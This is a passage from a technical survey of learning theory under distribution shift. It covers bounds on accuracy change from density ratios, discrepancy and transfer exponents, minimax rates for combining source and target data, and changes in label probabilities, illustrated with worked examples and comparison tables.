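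Suppose each input has a feature u, which is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and a marker showing whether the input belongs to a small group. Outside the group, the label is 1 when u = 1 and 0 when u = −1. Inside the group, the labels are reversed. A model ignores the marker and uses the score g = 5u, so it is always right outside the group and always wrong inside it.

If the group makes up 5% of the source and 50% of the target, accuracy falls from 95% to 50%. Yet every score is 5 away from zero, and η is always 0 or 1, so neither kind of boundary mass predicts the fall. The density ratio is only 10 inside the group and about 0.53 outside, and the margin condition carries over to the target, with α = ∞ on both distributions. This time the entire 45-point fall is excess risk, because the Bayes rule is 100% accurate on both distributions.

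The scores have the same distribution on the target as on the source, so they would not reveal the problem in unlabelled target data. Calibration on the source does not help either. With the score 2.94u, the model is calibrated on the source, since it assigns a probability of 95% to its prediction at every input and is right on 95% of the source.

The density ratio does limit the error rate itself. If the labels at each input stay the same, the target error is at most B times the source error, a fact that Wu, Winston and colleagues (2019) use in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*. The group example attains this limit, since 10 × 5% = 50%. For the Bayes rule in the narrow-interval example, the limit is 250%, which is useless.

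### Assumptions that rule it out

To bound accuracy through boundary mass, we have to assume that the model makes few errors away from the boundary. Suppose that at every input with |g(x)| > t the model is wrong with probability at most ε. Then

error rate on Q ≤ F_Q(t) + ε ≤ B F_P(t) + ε.

This must hold within every group that the shift could make more common, not just on average over the source.

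Under the stronger assumption that the model's probability is within ε of η(x) at every input, its excess risk on the target is at most 2BCε^(1+α), by the same argument as for plug-in classifiers. Its target accuracy is also within ε of its average confidence there, which can be computed from unlabelled target inputs. In the group example with g = 5u, the model's probability is off by more than 0.99 throughout the group.

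Smoothness of η offers another route. We can treat reweighting as a displacement in which the labels do not stay attached. For a pair of inputs X and X′, we can match up their labels so that they differ with probability |η(X) − η(X′)|. If η has Lipschitz constant L_η, an optimal transport plan therefore gives

|accuracy on P − accuracy on Q| ≤ Pr(h(X) ≠ h(X′)) + L_η W(P, Q).

The displacement bound, with its margin condition on the score, controls the first term. In the narrow-interval example, the plan sends x to 0.1x and flips no predictions. With L_η = 1/2 and Wasserstein distance W = 0.45, the bound is 22.5 points, which equals the observed fall. The bound is not similarly useful in the group example. If the marker moves an input a short distance, η changes too abruptly for L_η to be small, and if it moves the input a long way, the Wasserstein distance is large.

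### Total variation and discrepancy

Other bounds don't use margins. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference |Q(A) − P(A)| over all sets of inputs A. Since a(x) lies between 0 and 1, reweighting changes the accuracy of any classifier by at most this distance. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) prove a version that also allows η to change. Their bound adds the average of |η_P − η_Q| under P or Q, whichever is smaller. It uses twice the total variation distance, but the distance itself is enough for accuracy.

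In the group example the distance is 0.45, equal to the fall. In the narrow-interval example it is 0.9, four times the actual fall. It reaches its maximum of 1 whenever source and target don't overlap, even if they are only 0.01 apart. Ben-David and colleagues name two further drawbacks: no method can estimate the distance accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and it includes sets on which no classifier of interest would err.

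Their alternative considers only the sets on which two classifiers from a class H disagree:

disc = the maximum, over h and h′ in H, of |Q(h ≠ h′) − P(h ≠ h′)|.

This is half of what they call the HΔH-divergence. Their main bound is

error on Q ≤ error on P + disc + λ,

where λ is the smallest sum of source and target error that a single classifier in H can achieve. To see why it holds, let k be that classifier. The target error of h is at most the target error of k plus the share of target inputs on which h and k disagree. That share exceeds the corresponding source share by at most disc, and on the source they can disagree only where one of them errs.

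Unlabelled samples suffice to estimate disc when H has a finite VC dimension, but the allowance for sampling error can be large. For linear classifiers on 10 coordinates, with 10,000 inputs from each distribution and 95% confidence, the theorem adds about 0.6 to its bound on the error rate, though the lemma behind it would justify adding only half as much. Estimating λ requires target labels.

λ also counts label noise twice. If source and target are identical in the running example, the bound on the error rate is 75%, although the true value is 25%. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, avoid this by comparing h with the best classifiers in H on each distribution, h_P and h_Q:

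error on Q ≤ error of h_Q on Q + P(h ≠ h_P) + disc + P(h_P ≠ h_Q).

When the two distributions are identical, this gives the correct 25% for the Bayes rule. If h_P is the Bayes rule, the margin condition can also help, because it bounds P(h ≠ h_P) in terms of h's excess risk on the source.

A small discrepancy does not guarantee a small target error. Domain-adversarial training learns features that have similar distributions on the source and target, while keeping the source error low. Wu and colleagues point out that this reduces two terms of the bound but can increase the third. Suppose that half of the source images and a quarter of the target images show dogs, and the rest show cats. If the features have the same distribution on both, a classifier that is perfect on the source can be at most 75% accurate on the target.

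Conversely, a large discrepancy doesn't rule out learning. Kpotufe and Martinet consider a source uniform on a cube and a target uniform on a flat slice through it. For linear classifiers the discrepancy is at least 1/2, yet source data can still help a learner predict on the slice.

### Searching for one harmful alternative

The discrepancy is a maximum over all pairs of classifiers, most of which have nothing to do with the one in use. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, fix h and train a second classifier, the critic k, to agree with h on the source and disagree with it on the target. Apart from sampling error, their bound is

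error on Q ≤ error on P + Q(h ≠ k) − P(h ≠ k).

The bound holds if the true labels differ from h's predictions no more harmfully than the critic's predictions do. With 10,000 fresh examples from each distribution and 95% confidence, it adds only about 2.7 percentage points to allow for sampling error.

The critics were linear classifiers on features from a deep network. The bound held almost every time across a wide range of image benchmarks and training methods, including for accuracy drops as large as 70%. This is good evidence for shifts like those in the benchmarks. But, as Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge, their assumption is equivalent to the bound apart from sampling error, so nobody can confirm it for a new shift without target labels.

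The table shows the bounds for both examples, ignoring sampling error. In the narrow-interval example, H contains the thresholds on the line. In the group example, H contains either every rule based on u and the marker, or only rules based on u.

| Upper bound on target error | Narrow interval (true value 47.5%) | Group, H uses the marker (true value 50%) | Group, H ignores the marker (true value 50%) |
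|---|---|---|---|
| B times the source error | 250% | 50% | 50% |
| Source error plus total variation | 115% | 50% | 50% |
| Ben-David and colleagues | 187.5% | 50% | 60% |
| Mansour and colleagues | 137.5% | 50% | 50% |
| Rosenfeld and Garg | 70% | 50% | 5%, which is false |

The last column shows the drawback of a tighter bound. When no classifier in H can use the marker, disc is zero and the whole problem is in λ, which cannot be observed without target labels. A critic without access to the marker cannot find the group either.

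Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, show that the critic can also miss a problem because of the loss it is trained on. Disagreement is a step function, which training cannot maximise directly, so the critic is trained on a smooth substitute. They prove that the existing substitutes can fail to find the true maximum even with unlimited data. For example, with ten classes, the ideal critic under Rosenfeld and Garg's loss disagrees with h only where the target density is more than 1.8 times the source density, while the true maximum requires disagreement wherever the ratio exceeds 1.

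Marchant and colleagues propose a loss without this flaw, and with it they found a larger discrepancy in almost 80% of the scenarios they tested. Their proof, however, assumes the critic can be any function. In that case the maximum discrepancy equals the total variation distance, so a practical bound still depends on choosing a restricted class of critics that contains a sufficiently harmful one.

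### Target inputs that the source never produces

When part of the target lies outside the source, w is unbounded and total variation can be close to 1. Wu and colleagues obtain a guarantee by assuming that each target input connects to the source through a chain of nearby inputs with the same label. In their example, the source has small and medium-sized cats and dogs, and the target has medium-sized and large ones. If the learned features vary smoothly and keep the source classes apart, the correct label can spread from the medium-sized animals to the large ones.

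*Beyond Discrepancy* (Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) argues that bounds based on discrepancy or density ratios are often too pessimistic, since many models work well on targets that look very different from the source. It assumes that some feature map places every target input close to a source input with the same best label. It also assumes two hard margins. The best label must be more probable than any other by at least a fixed amount, and inputs with different best labels must be at least a minimum distance apart.

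A learner may not be able to identify a good feature map even if one exists. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that source data are enough if every map that preserves the best source accuracy also connects the two distributions correctly. Otherwise, unlabelled target inputs may eliminate the bad maps, and if they don't, the learner needs some target labels. These guarantees are for very large samples and apply to a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on the chosen features, not to an existing model like the one in the group example.

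### Covariate and concept shift in one bound

Earlier bounds for simultaneous changes in the inputs and in η include an average of |η_P(x) − η_Q(x)|. Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that this average can be meaningless. Where the source has no inputs, η_P can take any value without changing the source distribution. They instead compare label probabilities at pairs of inputs that a transport plan matches. For two labels, their bound has the form

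loss on Q ≤ loss on P + L_g L₁ W + L₂ E|η_P(X) − η_Q(X′)|,

where L_g is the Lipschitz constant of the model, and L₁ and L₂ limit how fast the loss changes with the model's output and with the label. Their W includes a small penalty that makes the plan unique. Under pure reweighting the last term is usually positive, because the plan pairs inputs at different positions.

To apply the bound to accuracy, we can again use the ramp loss, with L₁ = 1/γ and L₂ = 1. The error rate then rises by at most

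F_P(γ) + L_g W/γ + E|η_P(X) − η_Q(X′)|.

Boundary mass on the source is again useful, but only together with a term for the labels.

Chen and Xia estimate both kinds of shift from labelled samples of source and target. The usual estimate of W is much too large in high dimensions, so they correct it using the distances between random halves of the same sample. Their estimate of the label term compares individual labels, so it includes label noise as well as shift. In the running example with identical source and target, the labels of two nearby inputs differ with average probability 1/3, although the true label term is zero. Chen and Xia prove a bound on this bias and expect the bias to be small in practice, but it is small only if the inputs nearly determine the labels.

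They tested the method on enzyme stability, training a network on one enzyme family and predicting for 179 others. The bound was generally only slightly above the observed error. The task was regression with an absolute-error loss, which is continuous, so the test did not show how tight the corresponding bound on accuracy would be.

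## Training on one input distribution and predicting on another

A team can train a new classifier for the target instead of reusing an old one, using n_P labelled examples from the source and n_Q from the target, where n_Q is usually much smaller. Under covariate shift, η is the same on both distributions, so a source label is as informative about the Bayes rule as a target label at the same input. How much the source data help therefore depends on how many source examples lie close to target inputs. The margin condition now applies to the target distribution, because only mistakes there add to the excess risk.

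### Source mass around a target input

Kpotufe and Martinet describe this coverage with a single number, the transfer exponent γ (unrelated to earlier uses of the letter). Let B(x, r) be the ball of radius r around x. Source and target have transfer exponent γ if some constant c > 0 satisfies

P(B(x, r)) ≥ c r^γ Q(B(x, r))

for almost every target input x and every r up to the diameter of the input space. If the inequality holds for one γ, it holds for every larger one, so the smallest is the one that counts. With γ = 0, every neighbourhood of a target input has at least a fixed fraction of its target probability under the source. With γ = 1, that fraction may shrink in proportion to r.

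Their examples cover the main cases:

- **Bounded density ratio.** If the ratio is at most B, every ball is at most B times as likely under the target as under the source, so γ = 0.
- **A source that thins out at a point.** Let the target be uniform on [−1, 1] and the source density proportional to |x|^γ. The ball of radius r around 0 has probability r under the target and r^(1+γ) under the source, so the transfer exponent is γ. The density ratio is unbounded here.
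- **A target of lower dimension.** If the source fills a space of dimension d_P and the target lies on a surface of dimension d_Q inside it, a small ball has source probability of order r^(d_P) and target probability of order r^(d_Q). Hence γ = d_P − d_Q, although no density ratio exists.
- **Target inputs outside the source.** Some balls then have positive target probability and no source probability, so γ = ∞. This includes every target of higher dimension than the source. The exponent is also infinite if the source density vanishes faster than any power, for example like exp(−1/|x|) at 0.

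The exponent γ depends on which distribution is used for training and which for prediction. It is 1 when the training inputs come from a cube and the prediction inputs from a flat slice through it, but infinite when the two are swapped.

### What source and target examples are worth

Suppose that η has smoothness β ≤ 1, that the target satisfies the margin condition with exponent α, and that every ball around a target input has target probability of at least a constant times r^d. Kpotufe and Martinet prove that the minimax excess risk on the target is then, up to constants,

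N^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)), where N = n_P^((2β+d)/(2β+d+γ)) + n_Q.

The lower bound also requires αβ ≤ d. With target data alone, N = n_Q and the formula gives the plug-in rate from the setting without shift. With source data alone, the excess risk is of order

n_P^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d+γ)).

Learning from the source is therefore as slow as learning in d + γ dimensions without shift. When the target lies on a lower-dimensional surface, d + γ is the source's dimension.

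With both samples, N acts as the equivalent number of target examples. In the running example, η(x) = 1/2 + x/2, the target is uniform and the source density is |x|, so α, β, d and γ are all 1, and n_P source examples are equivalent to n_P^(3/4) target examples. Ignoring constants, 10,000 source examples are equivalent to 1,000 target examples, and the excess risk is of order 1,000^(−2/3) = 0.01. Adding 50 labelled target examples would lower this risk by about 3%, while adding 5,000 would divide it by 3.3.

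The table varies how sharply the source thins out at the boundary and keeps everything else the same.

| Source density proportional to | γ | Target examples worth 10,000 source examples | Source data needed to halve the excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant | 0 | 10,000 | 2.8 times |
| \|x\| | 1 | 1,000 | 4 times |
| \|x\|³ | 3 | 100 | 8 times |
| \|x\|⁹ | 9 | 10 | 64 times |
| exp(−1/\|x\|) | ∞ | 1 | no amount is guaranteed to suffice |

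The source's mass near the boundary would be a misleading guide to accuracy on the target here. The source with density |x| has α = 2 and looks easier than the target, but it rarely produces inputs near the boundary, which the learner needs most.

The target's α enters through the factor 1 + α, which speeds up learning from both samples equally and doesn't affect how many target examples a source example counts as. If the target's density has no lower bound, α does affect this conversion, because 2β + d becomes (2+α)β + d in both places it occurs in N and in the outer exponent. For γ = 1 in the running example, 10,000 source examples would then count as about 1,600 target examples instead of 1,000, but the excess risk would fall more slowly as N grows, with exponent 1/2 instead of 2/3.

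Kpotufe and Martinet note that source data alone can give rates faster than n_P^(−1/2) if α is large. Under the strong density assumption, this requires 2αβ > d + γ. But at an ordinary boundary, where η crosses 1/2 inside the target's support, αβ is at most 1, so such rates are possible only in one dimension and with γ < 1.

### Why the rate is attainable, and why no learner beats it

The classifier that attains the rate pools both samples, finds the k examples nearest to x, and predicts their majority label. In the running example with 10,000 source examples, k is about 100. At x = 0, the nearest 100 examples lie within about 0.1, since 1% of the source probability is there. 1,000 uniform target examples would also put 100 in that window, which is why 10,000 converts to 1,000.

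In general, a ball of radius r around a target input contains at least about n_P r^(d+γ) + n_Q r^d examples. Averaging m labels leaves a random error of order 1/√m, and η varies by up to order r^β within the ball. The two errors are equal when

n_P r^(2β+d+γ) + n_Q r^(2β+d) ≈ 1.

The estimate of η is then off by about r^β, so the split at δ gives an excess risk of order r^(β(1+α)). Solving for r with each sample separately gives the two rates above.

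The proof must also bound the distances to the k nearest neighbours, which depend on one another. Kpotufe and Martinet divide the data into k batches, each with the same mix of source and target examples, and take the nearest neighbour of x in each batch. The k nearest neighbours overall are at least as close to x as these k, whose distances are independent of one another. The nearest neighbour in a batch is further than t from x only if every source and target example in the batch lies outside the ball of radius t around x. The transfer exponent bounds the probability of this.

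The proof of the lower bound divides the cube into cells of side r and chooses about r^(αβ−d) of them. At the centre of each chosen cell, η differs from 1/2 by an amount of order r^β, and the learner doesn't know whether it is above or below. Together the centres have a target probability of order r^(αβ), the most the margin condition allows. The source puts only r^γ times as much probability on each centre as the target does, and puts the rest on a surrounding ring where η is exactly 1/2 and the labels carry no information.

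To detect a deviation of r^β from a fair coin, the learner needs about r^(−2β) labels from the centre. It gets about n_P r^(d+γ) + n_Q r^d. If this is too few, it guesses wrong in a constant fraction of the cells, and the excess risk is of order r^β · r^(αβ). Setting the number of labels needed equal to the number received gives the same equation for r as before, so the bounds match. The input distributions do not depend on the direction of the deviation in each cell, so knowing both distributions exactly, or having unlimited unlabelled data, would not improve the rate.

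In practice γ is unknown, which makes it hard to decide whether target labels are worth collecting. Kpotufe and Martinet adapt an algorithm by Berlind and Urner that goes through a pool of unlabelled target inputs and requests a label only if fewer than k of an input's 2k nearest neighbours are labelled or due to be labelled. It repeats this for a range of k and later picks a suitable k at each input. The algorithm attains the minimax rate, up to logarithmic factors, without being given γ, α or β. If the target density is also bounded, it is very likely to request no labels when the pool is smaller than about n_P^(d/(d+γ)), which is about 100 inputs for the 10,000 source examples above. With a pool of a few hundred it may still request labels, although the minimax rate suggests they add little until there are about 1,000.

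### An easy transfer can come with a large fall in accuracy

The minimax rate concerns a classifier trained for the target, and γ doesn't bound how much an existing model's accuracy changes. Kpotufe and Martinet note that the exponent captures how hard the problem is for the best possible procedure, not how a fixed set of classifiers interacts with the two distributions.

The group example from the previous section has a density ratio of at most 10, so γ = 0, the easiest case for transfer. The accuracy of the model that ignores the marker still falls from 95% to 50%. A new nearest-neighbour classifier trained on 10,000 source examples would have about 500 from the small group and could learn that group's labels. In the narrow-interval example, γ is also 0, and even the Bayes rule's accuracy falls from 75% to 52.5%.

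Conversely, γ can be infinite even when accuracy does not fall. Let the source in the running example be uniform on [−7/8, 7/8] and the target uniform on [−1, 1]. The rule "predict 1 when x is at least 0" is more accurate on the target (75%) than on the source (72%), because the inputs that only the target includes have more predictable labels.

The theorems also don't give the constants in the rate, which depend on c, C and the smoothness of η. So even for a newly trained classifier, the rate describes how fast the excess risk shrinks but not how large it is.

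### Averaging over the target, and looking near the boundary

The transfer exponent reflects the worst target input. One badly covered point is enough to make it large, even if the source covers the rest well. Galbraith and Kpotufe (2023), in *Classification Tree Pruning Under Covariate Shift*, average over the target instead. Divide the target's support into cells E of size about r. The pair has aggregate transfer exponent γ̄ if, for every such grid,

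the sum over cells of Q(E)/P(E) ≤ constant · r^(−γ̄).

If source and target are the same, every term is 1 and the sum counts the cells, so γ̄ is the dimension d. The exponent therefore includes the dimension, and we should compare it with γ + d. In the resulting source rate,

n_P^(−β(1+α)/((2+α)β+γ̄)),

γ̄ takes the place of γ + d in the earlier rate without a density assumption. Under mild conditions it is never larger.

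Suppose the target is uniform on a square and the source density falls to zero like the cube of the distance to either a point or a line. The transfer exponent γ is 3 in both cases, so γ + d = 5. But the aggregate exponent γ̄ is 3 for the point and 4 for the line, because the source covers more cells poorly near a line than near a point. In simulations with 1,000 source and 100 target examples, Galbraith and Kpotufe found that the error followed the aggregate exponent when the two measures conflicted.

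When the target is uniform, the gain is smaller than it appears, because the strong density assumption holds and Kpotufe and Martinet's faster rate applies. For α = β = 1, that rate has exponent 2/7. Using the aggregate exponent improves this to 1/3 for the point but gives 2/7 again for the line.

These results use a decision tree that repeatedly halves the input space along each coordinate and predicts from the average label in a cell. Large cells contain more examples but mix inputs with different values of η. Choosing the cell size by cross-validation on a few target examples is unreliable. Galbraith and Kpotufe start from the smallest cell around x and compute a confidence interval for η(x) from all the source and target labels in it. They repeat this for progressively larger cells and keep the overlap of all the intervals so far. The procedure stops when the overlap lies entirely on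 one side of 1/2 or when the intervals no longer overlap, which indicates that the cell is too large. It attains the rate up to logarithmic factors without knowing α, β or γ̄.

Poor coverage does most harm near the boundary. Galbraith and Kpotufe show this by calculating the aggregate exponent only over target inputs with |η(x) − 1/2| ≤ ε. Write γ̄(ε) for the result. Their bound on the excess risk from source data has two parts, one of order

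n_P^(−β(1+α)/((2+α)β+γ̄(ε)))

for the inputs near the boundary, and one of order ε^(−(1+γ̄/β))/n_P for the others. For a fixed ε the second part falls as 1/n_P, so with enough data only coverage near the boundary affects the rate.

In one example, the target is uniform on [0, 1], η(x) = x, and the source density is proportional to x³. Source data are scarce only near 0, where the label is almost always 0. Over the whole interval, γ̄ is 3 and the guaranteed exponent is 1/3. Near the decision boundary at x = 1/2, source data are plentiful, γ̄(ε) is 1, and the exponent rises to 1/2. Restricting attention to the boundary would not help if the source density were proportional to |x − 1/2|³ instead. The faster rate may appear only at large sample sizes. For a source density proportional to x^γ, the sample size required by the theorem grows like 4^γ.

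### Borrowing labels across a gap in the source

All these exponents are infinite if the source never produces some of the target inputs. Kpotufe and Martinet partly address this by letting their condition fail on a share ε of the target. With source data alone, this raises the bound on excess risk by at most ε, however large n_P is. In the example with a source on [−7/8, 7/8], ε is 1/8.

That is too pessimistic, because an input at x = 0.95 has the same best prediction as its neighbours at 0.85, which the source does produce. Fujikawa, Akimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing the Power of Vicinity-Informed Analysis for Classification under Covariate Shift*, build this into the measure. If η has Hölder constant L, they let each target input x borrow from its vicinity V(x), which consists of x itself and all x′ with

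2L ‖x − x′‖^β < |η(x) − 1/2|.

Within this distance η changes by less than half of its gap to 1/2, so the best label stays the same. They then define the exponent τ by

E_Q[ the smallest value of 1/P(B(x′, r)) over x′ in V(X) ] ≤ constant · r^(−τ).

The guaranteed source rate is n_P^(−(1+α)/(2+α+max(1, τ/β))), with an extra logarithmic factor when τ = β. In the example with the gap, L = 1/2, so the prediction at x can use source data anywhere between x/2 and 3x/2. This range overlaps the source distribution for every target input, so τ = 1 and the excess risk falls at least as fast as n_P^(−1/2), up to a logarithmic factor.

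The vicinity is widest far from the boundary and shrinks to a point at the boundary, so the method helps only if the missing inputs have clear labels. If the source left out the inputs between −1/8 and 1/8 instead, those closest to 0 would have no source inputs in their vicinity. The measure can also be too conservative. If the source covered only [−0.4, 0.4], the vicinities of inputs beyond 0.8 would not reach it, and τ would be infinite. Yet a nearest-neighbour classifier would predict correctly there, since the examples near 0.4 mostly have label 1.

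Fujikawa and colleagues tested the theory on synthetic data of this kind, with 10 target examples and between 256 and 262,144 source examples. They ran nearest-neighbour classifiers that differed only in k. When they set k by their own formula, the excess risk fell at the predicted rate. When they set k by an earlier theory, in which the gap makes the source data useless, the excess risk stayed flat. Tuning a classifier with a pessimistic measure of shift can therefore make it less accurate. But their formula requires α, β and τ, which are unknown for real data.

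They also prove that τ is never larger than γ + d, so their rate is at least as good as Kpotufe and Martinet's rate without a density assumption. It is not always as good as Kpotufe and Martinet's rate with that assumption. For identical uniform distributions in the running example, their exponent is 1/2, below the minimax exponent of 2/3.

### Targets close to a surface

The third of Kpotufe and Martinet's examples requires data to lie exactly on a low-dimensional surface, which real data rarely do. For example, one person's handwritten digits may be scattered near such a surface within a large collection of images. In *Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds*, Wang, Deb and Mukherjee (2025) ask how much scatter matters. Their target lies within a distance ρ of a d-dimensional surface, and the source fills the surrounding D-dimensional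 space.

The answer depends on a threshold,

κ = N^(−1/(2β+d)), where N = n_P^((2β+d)/(2β+D)) + n_Q.

This N is the same as Kpotufe and Martinet's with γ = D − d. The threshold is the width of the window over which the best estimator averages. If ρ is well below κ, the scatter is too small to notice, and the minimax squared error is of order N^(−2β/(2β+d)), as if the target lay exactly on the surface. If ρ is well above κ, the target looks D-dimensional inside the window, although its examples are denser than if they were spread over the whole space. The rate becomes

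(n_P + n_Q ρ^(−(D−d)))^(−2β/(2β+D)),

so each target example counts as ρ^(−(D−d)) source examples. For β = 1, d = 1, D = 3 and 100,000 source examples, κ is about 0.1. At ρ = 0.1 a target example is worth about 100 source examples, and at ρ = 0.3 only about 11.

This regression result concerns the squared error in estimating a conditional mean at a single point, and it doesn't use the margin condition. With labels of 0 and 1, the conditional mean is η, so a bound on the average error over the target distribution would also bound a plug-in classifier's excess risk. However, the result doesn't establish a minimax rate for classification. It allows β > 1, which the nearest-neighbour analysis excludes.

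### When two samples beat the better one

Kpotufe and Martinet's rate for both samples is, up to a constant, no better than the faster of the two rates for one sample, because the formula for N adds the two samples' contributions and a sum of two positive numbers is at most twice the larger. Zamolodtchikov (2026), in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, shows that in regression, combining the samples can give a faster rate than using either alone.

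The theory also applies to unbounded inputs, for which transfer exponents typically become infinite. It measures how well the source covers the target by the largest g for which the average of p(X)^(−g) over the target is finite, where p is the source density. The more often the target produces inputs that are rare in the source, the smaller this g is. A second index, s, is defined in the same way with the target density in place of p, and measures how well the target covers itself.

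For example, let the inputs be numbers above 1, with a target density proportional to x^(−2) and a source density proportional to x^(−1.25). The source has the heavier tail, so it covers the rare, large target inputs better. The indices are g = 0.8 and s = 0.5. For β = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms, a million source examples alone give a squared error of order 10^(−4), as do 100 million target examples alone. Together they give about 3.6 × 10^(−5), because the target examples are denser among common inputs and the source examples are denser among rare ones. To benefit from both, the estimator has to choose the number of neighbours separately at each input.

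Such gains occur only when one index is above 2β/(2β+d), the other is below it, and the sample sizes are in a certain range. The theory also excludes source densities that fall to zero like |x|^γ at a point, so it doesn't show whether the running example would benefit in the same way.

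## When the label probabilities change

The transfer rates in the previous section assume that η is the same on source and target. If it changes from η_P to η_Q, the harm to accuracy depends on whether the change is small at every input, whether it moves the decision boundary, and whether the learner knows what kind of change to expect.

### A small change at every input

Suppose that η_P(x) and η_Q(x) differ by at most ε at every x. A fixed classifier is right at x with probability η(x) or 1 − η(x), depending on its prediction, and both change by at most ε. Averaging over the inputs gives

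|accuracy on P − accuracy on Q| ≤ ε.

The bound of ε on the change in accuracy holds without a margin condition, and adding one would not improve it. Let η_P be 0.1 to the left of 0 and 0.9 to the right, which is a hard margin. If the labels become noisier and these values change to 0.15 and 0.85, the Bayes rule's accuracy falls from 90% to 85%, a drop equal to ε = 0.05. None of this drop is excess risk, because the Bayes rule stays the same.

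The margin condition matters when we ask what it costs to use the source's Bayes rule on the target. The answer is the earlier bound for plug-in classifiers, with η_P in the role of an estimate of η_Q. The two Bayes rules can disagree only where η_Q(x) is within ε of 1/2, so if the target satisfies the margin condition and has no ties,

share of inputs on which the Bayes rules disagree ≤ Cε^α.

Each disagreement costs at most 2ε, which supplies the extra power of ε:

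excess risk of the source's Bayes rule on the target ≤ 2ε · Cε^α = 2Cε^(1+α).

In the running example, let the probability of label 1 drop by ε = 0.05 at every input (or to zero where it was below 0.05). The point where both labels are equally likely moves from 0 to 0.1. The two Bayes rules disagree on the 5% of inputs in between, and the source's rule is 0.25 percentage points less accurate on the target than the best rule. The bounds are 10% for the disagreement and one percentage point for the accuracy loss. Both are larger than the true values because they cover probabilities that cross 1/2 in either direction, whereas here the probabilities only fall. The accuracy bound also uses the maximum loss of 0.1 for every disagreement, while the actual loss falls from 0.1 at x = 0 to zero at x = 0.1.

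With the same ε, the bound on the loss is 4.6 points for a target with the cubic η from earlier (α = 1/3) and 0.1 points for one with the square-root η (α = 2).

The extra power of ε is lost if only the average change in η is small. Suppose that in the running example η_Q(x) = 1 − η_P(x) for inputs within s of 0, and η_Q = η_P elsewhere. The average change in η and the excess risk of the source's rule on the target are then both s²/2. The same construction works for any η, so no margin exponent makes the excess risk shrink faster than the average change.

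### The same boundary with a stronger or weaker signal

A large change in η can be harmless if it leaves the boundary in place. Cai and Wei study sources for which η_P(x) and η_Q(x) are never on opposite sides of 1/2, and measure how clearly the source labels favour the right answer. The source has relative signal exponent ζ if, for some constant c > 0 and every x,

|η_P(x) − 1/2| ≥ c |η_Q(x) − 1/2|^ζ.

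When ζ = 1, the source signal is at least a fixed fraction of the target signal. Where the target label probabilities are close to 1/2, the source signal is much stronger than the target signal if ζ < 1 and may be much weaker if ζ > 1.

Suppose also that η_Q has smoothness β ≤ 1, that the target satisfies the margin condition with exponent α, that αβ ≤ d, and that both input densities satisfy the strong density assumption on the same support. Cai and Wei prove that the minimax excess risk on the target is, up to constants,

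N^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)), where N = n_P^((2β+d)/(2ζβ+d)) + n_Q.

As with covariate shift, N is the equivalent number of target examples. But here the exponent of n_P exceeds 1 when ζ < 1, so a source example is worth more than a target example.

The table compares three sources with the same boundary, using the running example as the target. The Bayes rule is 75% accurate on the target in every row. The last two columns omit constants.

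| Source label probability | ζ | Accuracy of the Bayes rule on the source | Target examples worth 10,000 source examples | Source data needed to halve the excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 ± √\|x\|/2, with the sign of x | 1/2 | 83% | 1,000,000 | 2 times |
| 1/2 + x/2 | 1 | 75% | 10,000 | 2.8 times |
| 1/2 + x³/2 | 3 | 62.5% | about 50 | 11 times |

To see why the first source is so valuable, consider the inputs around x = 0.01. The target label there is 1 with probability 50.5%, and the source label with probability 55%. The source signal is ten times as strong, and the number of labels needed to tell a biased coin from a fair one falls with the square of the bias, so one source label does the work of 100 target labels. In general, a learner that averages over a window of radius r has to detect a target signal of order r^β, which appears in the source as a signal of order r^(ζβ).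 The best r therefore solves

n_P r^(2ζβ+d) + n_Q r^(2β+d) ≈ 1,

and this gives the formula for N. A weak signal with ζ > 1 slows learning as much as a transfer exponent of 2β(ζ − 1) would under covariate shift.

As ζ approaches 0, the source labels become almost noiseless and the source-only exponent in this example approaches 2. This agrees with the earlier result that a threshold can be estimated to within about 1/n from noiseless labels, because the excess error on the target grows with the square of the distance between the estimated and true thresholds.

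The classifier that attains the rate takes the nearest neighbours of x from each sample and weights their labels by signal strength. For the first source in the table and 10,000 source examples, r is about 0.01, and each source label gets ten times the weight of a target label. Choosing these weights requires knowing β and ζ. An adaptive version of the classifier adds one neighbour at a time and predicts as soon as the labels collected so far favour one class clearly enough. It comes within a logarithmic factor of the minimax rate and does not require α, β or ζ as inputs.

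All of this depends on the shared boundary, which also lets a learner succeed with no target data. Cai and Wei justify the assumption for crowdsourcing by arguing that workers should do no worse than random guessing. That is plausible for careless mistakes but not for systematic ones. If most workers mistake one species of bird for another, collecting more of their labels will not correct the error.

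### Sources with a different boundary

In some sources, the labels are biased towards one answer in a predictable way. Reeve, Cannings and Samworth (2021), in *Adaptive transfer learning*, give the example of predicting who is at risk of a disease. The large source sample records label 1 only for people whom a test has shown to be at risk. The small target sample comes from testing people at random. Suppose that 40% of those at risk have taken the test, whatever their other characteristics. Then η_P(x) = 0.4 η_Q(x), so the source's Bayes rule predicts 0 for everyone. The source data are still informative, because η_Q exceeds 1/2 exactly where η_P exceeds 0.2.

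In the general model, a decision tree divides the inputs into a few cells, for example by region and income. Within each cell, η_P(x) is within Δ of g(η_Q(x)), where the transfer function g satisfies

[g(z) − g(1/2)] / (z − 1/2) ≥ φ for some φ > 0 and every z ≠ 1/2.

In the example, g(z) = 0.4z and φ = 0.4. The condition ensures that η_P moves away from g(1/2) when η_Q moves away from 1/2. If η_P(x) is on the wrong side of g(1/2), η_Q(x) must be within Δ/φ of 1/2. By the argument at the start of this section, a rule that compares η_P with g(1/2) in each cell therefore has a target excess risk of at most 2C(Δ/φ)^(1+α).

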